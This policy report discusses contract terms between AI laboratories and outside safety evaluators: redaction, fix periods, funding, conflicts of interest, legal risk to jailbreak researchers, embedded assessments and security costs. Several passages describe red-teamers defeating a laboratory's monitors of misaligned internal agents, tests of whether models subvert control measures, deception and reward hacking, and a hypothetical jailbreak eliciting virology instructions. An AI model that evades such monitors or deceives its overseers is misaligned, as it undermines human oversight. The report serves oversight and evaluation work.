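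OpenAI's playbook also recommends that reports describe the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results, subject to security and confidentiality. An evaluator can use this recommendation in negotiations by attaching the list to the contract and asking the laboratory to approve those items in advance. The budget alone can change a score. When AISI raised its token limit from 10 million to 100 million in simulated hacking tests, performance improved by up to 59%.

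ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, says evaluators should also state the context of use. A result about typical users may not apply to malicious ones.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. This is a good reason to publish as much evidence as possible, not just the evaluator's verdict. Where the laboratory removes evidence, the contract should let the evaluator mark each gap, give the reason, and state whether the redactions changed the overall impression. It should also set a date for reconsidering each redaction.

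### Time to fix a flaw

A laboratory wants time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, and the evaluator needs to know when it can publish. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days. A laboratory can often adjust a filter faster than that, though retraining a model may take longer. A reasonable starting point is 30 days, with one 30-day extension if the laboratory can show progress.

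The period should start when the evaluator sends a written report, so that the laboratory cannot delay it by disputing the flaw. It should end early if the laboratory fixes the flaw or someone else makes it public. The evaluator should also be able to test the fix, which AISI could not properly do with the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

The clause should cover only weaknesses that someone could exploit. OpenAI's principles, as Constantin describes them, give laboratories time to fix "findings", a broader term. A report that a laboratory ignores its own monitoring alarms is a finding, but publishing it might not help any attacker. If the clause covered every finding, the laboratory could delay publication of any bad news about itself.

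### Payment and independence

The contract should keep payment independent of the results, as OpenAI does, and make the fee due when the evaluator delivers its report. A laboratory that pays only for an "accepted" report could reject one it dislikes. Paying half the fee in advance would further reduce the pressure on the evaluator to please the laboratory.

No contract wording can stop an evaluator from hoping for another contract. If an evaluator gets $300,000 of its $1 million budget from one laboratory, an honest report could lose it that income and lead it to cut several jobs a year later, even though the fee for that report was unconditional. METR reduces this problem by relying on donations, but companies still provide it with access and tokens, so an evaluator that takes no fee can still fear losing access.

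Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that no settled funding system exists, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratory, so any consultancy that helps clients deploy AI, as Accenture does, is worth checking for such business.

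Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that laboratories would pay into and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to fund and accredit evaluators. Pooling the money would make an evaluator's income depend less on pleasing any one laboratory. But an industry body shouldn't choose who gets the money, because its members would still be selecting their own evaluators.

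AEF-1 provides a useful minimum on conflicts of interest but has gaps. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the laboratory or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers. An evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the answer to the question was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have revealed more than the question required.

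Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the laboratory under test from controlling the evaluator, but only requires the evaluator to disclose ownership stakes held by the laboratory's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the investment.

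*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects more broadly to the Forum's twelve members, citing their donors and the movement of staff between them and industry. The concern is reasonable, but excluding everyone with past ties would leave very few people who know how to test these models. A more practical rule would require staff to disclose relevant work and investments from the past four years, the period the journal *PNAS* uses. Anyone discussing a job with the laboratory should leave the evaluation.

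### Data, liability, termination and disputes

OpenAI's published excerpts do not cover liability, termination or disputes, so an evaluator should expect to negotiate these clauses without a public model.

| Clause | What the laboratory wants | What the evaluator needs | Terms that protect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | Early deletion of sensitive transcripts | Evidence to defend its results; no training on its questions | The laboratory keeps the transcripts for two years and does not train on them; the evaluator keeps a hash |
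| Liability | Compensation for leaks and damage | A limit it could survive | Each side pays for its own breaches, up to a fixed sum |
| Termination | Power to stop access immediately | Protection if its findings are unwelcome | Immediate suspension for listed security reasons, explained in writing; the right to publish survives |
| Disputes | No secrets revealed in court | A fast and cheap decision | A neutral expert, named in advance, decides within ten business days |

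Contracts often limit liability to the fees paid. For an unpaid evaluator, that limit would be zero, leaving the laboratory with no protection. The amount of the evaluator's insurance cover is a better limit, if the policy applies to this kind of work. The limit should also apply to the security-incident costs that OpenAI's 2026 rules require suppliers to reimburse.

The contract should separately cover damage a model does to third parties during a test. If the evaluator followed a procedure the laboratory had approved, the laboratory should pay, because it built the model and can better afford the loss. If the evaluator left open an internet connection it had promised to close, the evaluator should pay, up to its liability limit.

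The laboratory should also promise not to sue over reasonable methods or honest conclusions. It would keep the right to sue over a leak.

A laboratory's right to terminate "at any time for any reason" would undermine the publication clause, because the evaluator would know that a critical draft could end its access. Limiting termination to listed reasons makes it harder for the laboratory to respond this way, though it can always decline to renew. If a government order interrupts access, as one did in June 2026, the contract should extend the testing period by the number of days lost.

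During a dispute over redactions, the evaluator should be able to publish the undisputed text immediately, with the disputed passages blacked out. If the evaluator has to withhold the whole report, the laboratory benefits from every delay. These interim terms matter as much as who decides the dispute. OpenAI has a dispute-resolution protocol for its embedded assessors, so an outside evaluator can reasonably ask for one too.

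### A serious flaw a week before release

Suppose a nonprofit is testing an unreleased model with its filters on. On 2 March 2027 it finds a prompt that makes the model give dangerous virology instructions in 18 of 20 attempts. The laboratory wants to keep its planned release date of 9 March, and it asks the nonprofit to delay its report for 90 days.

The table shows what the nonprofit could do under three different contracts.

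| Date | Written approval, no deadline | 30-day fix period | No review or delay clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Tell only the laboratory | Tell the laboratory and a named government body | Publish everything, including the prompt |
| 9 March, if the model goes on sale unfixed | Nothing without approval | Warn the public that a serious flaw remains, without revealing the prompt | The same as on 2 March |
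| 1 April | Nothing without approval | Publish the report without the prompt, unless the laboratory has earned an extension | The same as on 2 March |
| 1 May | Nothing without approval | Publish the report without the prompt, even after an extension | The same as on 2 March |

Under the first contract, the laboratory doesn't need to ask for 90 days, because it can withhold approval for as long as it likes. The nonprofit could try to get around this by opening an ordinary account on 9 March and repeating the attack on the public version. Under one of OpenAI's excerpts, results from a publicly available version aren't confidential, but another requires approval to publish any of the evaluator's work, which includes the prompt. Whether customers learn about the flaw could therefore depend on which wording the nonprofit signed.

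The 30-day contract gives the laboratory a fair choice. It can postpone the release and fix the flaw privately, or release on time and accept a public warning. Attackers would learn from the warning that a weakness exists, but they would probably be looking for one anyway. Without the warning, customers would assume that the safeguards work.

If the contract has no clause delaying publication, the laboratory has to rely on the nonprofit's good sense. Publishing the prompt on 2 March would be reckless because attackers would have it ready on release day. A responsible nonprofit would wait, but a laboratory could reasonably refuse access on these terms.

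None of the contracts lets the nonprofit stop the release. If it believes the release would be dangerous, it can only try to persuade someone who has that power. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have direct access to a laboratory's board, and a small nonprofit should ask for at least one named director it can contact.

The nonprofit needs a clause that keeps its access open long enough to test whether a fix works. Suppose the laboratory says on 8 March that it has fixed the flaw. If the nonprofit repeats the prompt 20 times without success, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, that limit would fall to about 1%. The nonprofit should also try variations of the prompt, since a filter may block only the original.

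### Researchers without an agreement

Many people who test AI models have no contract except the terms of service. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), leading companies' terms in effect prohibited independent safety research, and their policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who broke the terms risked legal action or, more likely, a ban, which can end a study immediately.

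Computer misuse law is a less likely but more serious danger. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not break this law when he searched a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who types a jailbreak into their own account can make a similar argument. It is less clear how a court would treat someone who got past a technical barrier to reach data or tools that were closed to them.

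The risk rises once a company has told a researcher to stop. In 2016 a US appeals court held that the firm Power Ventures had broken the same law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook ordered it to stop. A banned researcher who opens a new account under another name could face a similar claim.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not protect someone measuring a model's bias or knowledge of virology, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing. Other countries have their own laws, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

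*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to safety research.

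No major laboratory appears to have adopted the full proposal since. Laboratories have instead expanded programmes for researchers they approve in advance, which do not help those they reject or do not know about. Even evaluators with agreements lack reliable protection, judging by the AI Evaluator Forum's call in September 2026 for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits.

A laboratory could object to a safe harbour because attackers, once caught, would claim to be researchers. It could reduce this problem by asking researchers to register their accounts and test plans beforehand, and by denying protection to anyone who uses or spreads the harmful output. A safe harbour also seems much less burdensome than privileged access, because the laboratory would not have to lower any safeguards or share any secrets.

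Until laboratories offer this, a researcher should ask for written permission before starting. Even a short email can help if it names the account, the model, the kind of test and the dates, and comes from someone authorised to give permission. The researcher should use a separate account for the work. If the laboratory tells the researcher to stop, they should stop and get legal advice before trying again.

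## Working inside the laboratory: the embedded assessments of 2026

Outside access to a laboratory's models is narrowest for researchers with no agreement and widest for evaluators who work inside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access. Both companies also made a looser commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

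Embedded evaluators use the laboratory's devices and premises, so it matters much less whether their own organisation has an audit certificate or manages its laptops well. The laboratory still has to trust the individuals. It also holds nearly all the evidence, so the two sides mostly negotiate over what the evaluators may tell anyone else.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

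METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within a category, which is a weakness because a category such as "training information" could cover one number or a whole finding. The categories would limit redactions more effectively if a neutral person ruled on borderline cases.

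METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its most important report on the company so far, came out three weeks later. It estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October, so about nine of the eleven weeks came before the October announcement. The redaction terms were also broader, since Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The report is therefore a poor test of the October terms, and METR's next one should be a better test.

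METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and drew on about 15 interviews and data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

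One especially useful record was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders see only public releases, but a company can use a model for months to help build its successor before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows how much less access evaluators usually get. METR (2026) had access through a programming interface for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. For the November assessment, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions.

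### What Anthropic redacted

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Access to internal documents also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which an evaluator with only an ordinary interface could not have done. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators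 implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that competitors could use to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

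The redactions seem to have made some of METR's conclusions harder for readers to check than others. METR was able to publish its benchmark analysis, which put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, close to the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR considered plausible after seeing all the evidence. The redacted evidence therefore does not appear to have changed the headline estimate much. However, some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations for the faster progress is missing, so readers have to take the figure of 80% largely on trust.

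Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious concern, since a report on the dangers of rapid AI progress should not help laboratories speed it up. But a laboratory could use the same argument to hide almost anything about how it does research. A good compromise would be to give the complete report to a second qualified reader, such as AISI, which could say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

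Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it was too small, too close to the company and able to stay only as long as Anthropic allowed. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. The November report weakens the charge of closeness, because METR contradicted a public statement by the company that had given it access. It does not answer the objection that Anthropic can end METR's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority to stay, which METR lacks. Anthropic set a target of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

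### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and gave each a different subject. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible.

METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within the selected run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from it. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and it plans to publish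 some findings as the work goes on.

Transluce published the most complete set of terms. Its staff will examine whether OpenAI's own tests of models in the later stages of training reliably catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

| Subject | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Time | Six weeks, starting in early December 2026 |
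| Models | A handful, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought |
| Records | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety-case documents |
| Further access | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Staff | OpenAI approves each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Premises and tools | Work on site with OpenAI's devices and infrastructure; Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests |
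| Payment | None to Transluce or its staff; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control of the report | Transluce has editorial control |
| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Internal-only models | Transluce cannot publish any results about them |
| Disclosure | Transluce can report which access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
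| Unredacted findings | These go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Disputes | Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Committee; it can also approach the Committee directly |

A safety case is a structured argument, based on testable claims, that a company is managing a risk adequately. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

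Transluce's terms are better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Transluce has editorial control and can go directly to people senior to those whose work it is assessing. The word "request" leaves some doubt about who has the final say over redactions, which in practice may depend on the Committee.

The ban on results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's deception tests misses 10% of lies by a released model and 40% of lies by an internal one. Transluce's public report could include only the first figure. It could say that restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers would not know how badly the test performed on the internal model. The Committee would see both figures, so the public would have to rely on it to act.

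Transluce should ask for this restriction to lapse when OpenAI releases the model. The confidentiality terms in OpenAI's older excerpts worked roughly this way. A later note with the missing figure would still be useful, because people would be using the model by then.

The evaluator's staff need OpenAI's approval, which is reasonable for people who will work in its offices, but this also lets the company exclude a critic. An evaluator should secure the right to say how many people the laboratory rejected and on what general grounds. The laboratory could keep the details private to protect the individuals.

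### Apollo Research and attestation

Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six people working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to undermine the measures meant to align or control them or their successors. The team will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert those measures.
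2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did attempt it, the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo Research plans one report on training and another on the remaining claims. Each will set out the methods and limits, including questions the team could not assess. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

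Under the most unusual term, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it (officially states that it is true) or the team can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo Research cannot simply publish the remark. It can look for proof in the monitor's logs, and if they show the gap, it no longer needs the engineer's account. If it can't find proof, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

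Requiring the company to confirm an employee's statement before it appears in a report helps keep faulty memories and casual remarks from becoming official findings. It also gives staff some protection, so engineers can talk more freely. That protection matters after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information.

But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over facts that no log would record, such as whether a manager discouraged someone from raising an alarm. A company would rarely attest to that. The right to disclose a refusal helps only if the description is specific. Readers would learn much more from "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement about gaps in monitoring during October" than from "OpenAI declined some attestations". The agreement should also treat silence as a refusal after a fixed period, perhaps ten business days.

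### The right to disclose restrictions

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all tell readers when a laboratory's restrictions affect their work, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". The disclosure reveals none of the laboratory's secrets, but it changes how readers should treat a reassuring result. A finding of no subversion is much less reassuring when readers know that the laboratory refused to provide a third of the records.

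It also discourages unnecessary redactions, because the public learns of each one. Anthropic's redactions received wide attention largely because METR could describe them. But METR found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide, and readers who know that evidence is missing still can't check it. Nobody outside can repeat the analysis either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights.

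If a small nonprofit cannot win a narrow redaction clause, this is probably the most valuable clause to insist on. It needs no technical infrastructure, and a laboratory that refuses it would have to explain why even the existence of a restriction should be secret.

### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols for embedded work include rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a wait before someone can move between an evaluator and the laboratory it assesses. Without one, an assessor who hopes to join the laboratory has a reason to soften a report on it. Working in the same office for months makes such moves more likely, because the staff get to know each other.

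Disclosure lets readers know about existing ties, while a waiting period before assessors can join a laboratory reduces the temptation to form new ones. Few people can do this work, and a long wait could deter many of them because they would want to keep that option open. Twelve months for anyone who worked inside the laboratory would be a reasonable compromise, since it would usually cover the writing and publication of the report.

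A laboratory's own screening for conflicts of interest is not enough. OpenAI, for example, has a strong reason to reject someone with ties to a rival, but less reason to reject someone with ties to OpenAI itself. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR discloses any conflict it cannot remove and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

A laboratory might also try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should still know about OpenAI's interest. An agreement for embedded work should rule out acquisition talks until the evaluator's report is public, or at least require both sides to disclose them.

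METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it also has to avoid carrying know-how from one to the other. The safest arrangement is to use different people at each company, but the six at Anthropic already equal about a quarter of the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What the evaluators study | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
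| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October | How much AI is speeding up research | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams can | Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and flagged behaviour | Remarks by staff need attestation or independent proof |
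| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | No published results on internal-only models |

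Anthropic's October arrangement gives the most access. On paper, its redaction terms are also narrower than those in OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, because they cover categories named in advance instead of all non-public information. However, OpenAI's arrangement guarantees that a board committee receives an unredacted report, and Anthropic and other laboratories should copy that guarantee.

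### Did OpenAI provide employee-level access?

Transluce says its access in this first phase "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

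Apollo Research had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo's acceptance of a narrower pilot doesn't mean it has changed its mind, since partial access may still be better than none. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitment under the White House Accord, but not Altman's more demanding promise.

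Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive models and research tools. They can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

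The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting small, but Altman did not describe his promise as a distant goal. Whether the narrow scope ruins the assessments depends on the claim being assessed. Apollo Research can use a few selected models to check whether demanding tests bring out subversion. Showing that no model has attempted subversion during internal use will be much harder, because that claim covers everything OpenAI's staff have done with its models.

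Monitoring records alone can't settle that claim, because they contain only what the monitors noticed. If the records showed six attempts, and the monitor had caught 30 of 50 harmless imitations planted by the assessors, its detection rate would be about 60% and the best estimate of the real total would be ten. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as imitations, which may be too optimistic. An assessor therefore needs permission to test the monitors as well as read their output. It also needs to know which internal uses the monitors don't cover. Employees are often the quickest source, and Von Arx says they help outsiders "find your blind spots".

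Most of these questions do not require full access to Slack, which includes personal and commercial messages unrelated to safety. A laboratory could instead let assessors search the channels where staff discuss monitoring, incidents and releases, and let any employee contact them privately about a safety concern. Private contact matters more, because an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to ask that manager for permission to talk.

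### Results so far

None of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have published a report from its pilot by 5 December 2026. Transluce's six-week pilot ends in mid-January at the earliest, and OpenAI can then see the report before release. Apollo Research's four-month pilot runs until at least mid-March. METR's *Updates* page listed nothing from the pilot on 23 November, but that page is incomplete, since it also omits METR's main November assessment of Anthropic.

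The closest thing to a result from inside OpenAI predates the programme. On 22 October METR published the findings of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for catching misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic, with a similar result. One or two people with a narrow task can therefore find real flaws quickly if the laboratory lets them attack the system itself.

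## Estimating the cost to a small nonprofit

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can use its devices and offices, but a nonprofit that tests from its own premises has to pay for its own security. A ten-person nonprofit that wants reduced-safeguard access from two laboratories would spend roughly $128,000 to $432,000 in the first year and $83,000 to $321,000 in each later year. More than half of the cost is staff time.

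The range is wide because few real prices are public. OpenAI's two sets of security rules include no cost estimates, and no evaluator appears to have published its security budget.

### Where the figures come from

The most important assumption is pay. METR's tax filing for 2024, as summarised on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, lists six technical staff who earned between about $145,000 and $268,000, including pay from related organisations. The budget therefore assumes $150,000 to $250,000 a year per person with benefits, or $75 to $125 an hour over 2,000 hours. Smaller groups pay similar amounts at the top. The highest-paid officer at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive capabilities of AI, earned about $181,000 in 2024, judging by figures from Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax filings.

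Audit prices come mostly from companies that sell audits or related services, and the figures conflict. Sprinto, which sells compliance software, estimates that a 40-person software company would be invoiced $9,000 to $13,000 in the first year, including $6,000 to $8,000 for the compliance software. This estimate is low partly because it assumes an auditor from the compliance software vendor's network. SOC2Auditors, a site that collects audit prices, gives $15,000 to $45,000 for a Type 2 audit alone at an organisation of up to 50 people. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Certification Cost* puts the audit fee at $7,000 to $15,000 for small environments. The budget uses a range of $7,000 to $45,000.

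Drata, another software seller, says that automation can cut total compliance costs by 30–50%. The budget does not count on this.

The figures for penetration testing, devices, background checks, lawyers' rates and insurance are assumptions, not published prices. A nonprofit should replace them with quotes before asking a funder for money.

| Item | Assumptions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
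| SOC 2 Type 2 audit | One a year | $7,000–45,000 | $7,000–45,000 |
| Audit preparation | Software at $6,000–8,000 a year; the high figure adds a $20,000 consultant in the first year | $6,000–28,000 | $6,000–8,000 |
| Amended audit report | None, or one for a laboratory that wants changes | $0–5,000 | $0–5,000 |
| Penetration test | Five days at $1,200, or ten at $2,000 | $6,000–20,000 | $6,000–20,000 |
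| Device management | Software at $5,000–10,000 a year; $1,000 for security keys; the high figure adds ten laptops at $1,500, then $5,000 a year for replacements | $6,000–26,000 | $5,000–15,000 |
| Background and identity checks | $200–1,000 a person, for ten people and then two new staff a year | $2,000–10,000 | $400–2,000 |
| Legal review | For each laboratory, 20 hours at $300 or 40 at $600; half the hours in later years | $12,000–48,000 | $6,000–24,000 |
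| Insurance | Cyber and professional liability | $4,000–20,000 | $4,000–20,000 |
| Security lead | Half-time for eight months and then quarter-time, or half-time throughout | $62,500–125,000 | $37,500–125,000 |
| Researchers' time: training and new procedures | Two to five days for each of the other nine staff, then one to three | $10,800–45,000 | $5,400–27,000 |
| Researchers' time: applications and negotiation | 80–240 hours for each laboratory, then half as many | $12,000–60,000 | $6,000–30,000 |
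| **Total** | | **$128,300–432,000** | **$83,300–321,000** |

The budget leaves out the cost of running the models, any compensation after a security incident, and office cameras, which OpenAI's 2025 rules require unless the company grants an exception.

The audit fee is only 5–10% of the first-year total. Staff time makes up about two-thirds of the low estimate and just over half of the high one. Mallette's *How Much Does a SOC 2 Audit Cost?* (2026), from an accounting firm, also warns that the cost goes beyond the fee.

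Much of that time is needed again every year, because OpenAI's 2026 rules require a subcontractor to assess its risks, train its staff and test its disaster recovery plan annually. As a result, 65–74% of the first-year cost recurs each year. A nonprofit planning three years of work would need about $295,000 to $1.07 million for security alone.

### The share of a small organisation's budget

Palisade is a useful comparison because it spent about $1.5 million in 2024, the cost of ten people at $150,000 each. The table uses tax figures from Impala's *Palisade Research* page, Siviq and ProPublica.

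| | Palisade Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Income in 2024 | $3.2 million | $13.6 million |
| Spending in 2024 | $1.5 million | $8.2 million |
| First-year cost as a share of income | 4–13% | 1–3% |
| First-year cost as a share of spending | 9–29% | 2–5% |
| Later yearly cost as a share of spending | 6–21% | 1–4% |

The METR column is too low, because METR would have more people to train, check and equip. The 29% for Palisade is probably too high. That figure is based on salaries of $250,000, but a ten-person organisation paying that much would spend at least $2.5 million a year, and $432,000 is about 17% of $2.5 million.

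Spending is a better measure than income here, because a nonprofit's income can change sharply from year to year. Palisade's income was $669,000 in 2023, the year it was founded. The low estimate would have been 19% of that income, but more than the roughly $120,000 Palisade spent that year.

A software company can recover the cost of an audit by winning customers who demand one, but nonprofit evaluators often have no such customers. METR got 99.7% of its 2024 income from contributions and none from selling services, so its donors would have paid for every audit and background check.

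### Fixed costs and repeated costs

| First-year cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly fixed: audit and preparation, penetration test, insurance, security lead | $85,500 | $238,000 |
| Rises with the number of staff: devices, checks, training | $18,800 | $81,000 |
| Repeats with each laboratory: legal review, applications, amended reports | $24,000 for two | $113,000 for two |

Small groups pay more per person because some costs are fixed. If the nonprofit had five people instead of ten, the low estimate would fall only to about $118,000, and the cost per person would rise from about $13,000 to $24,000.

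Meeting a second laboratory's requirements costs much less than meeting the first's. It adds $12,000 to $59,000 if the second laboratory accepts the same audit and background checks, so a nonprofit that has already satisfied one laboratory has good reason to apply to another. Even an accepted audit can add to the cost if it needs changes. SOC2Auditors puts the fee for amending a finished report at $2,000 to $5,000, based on what buyers say they paid.

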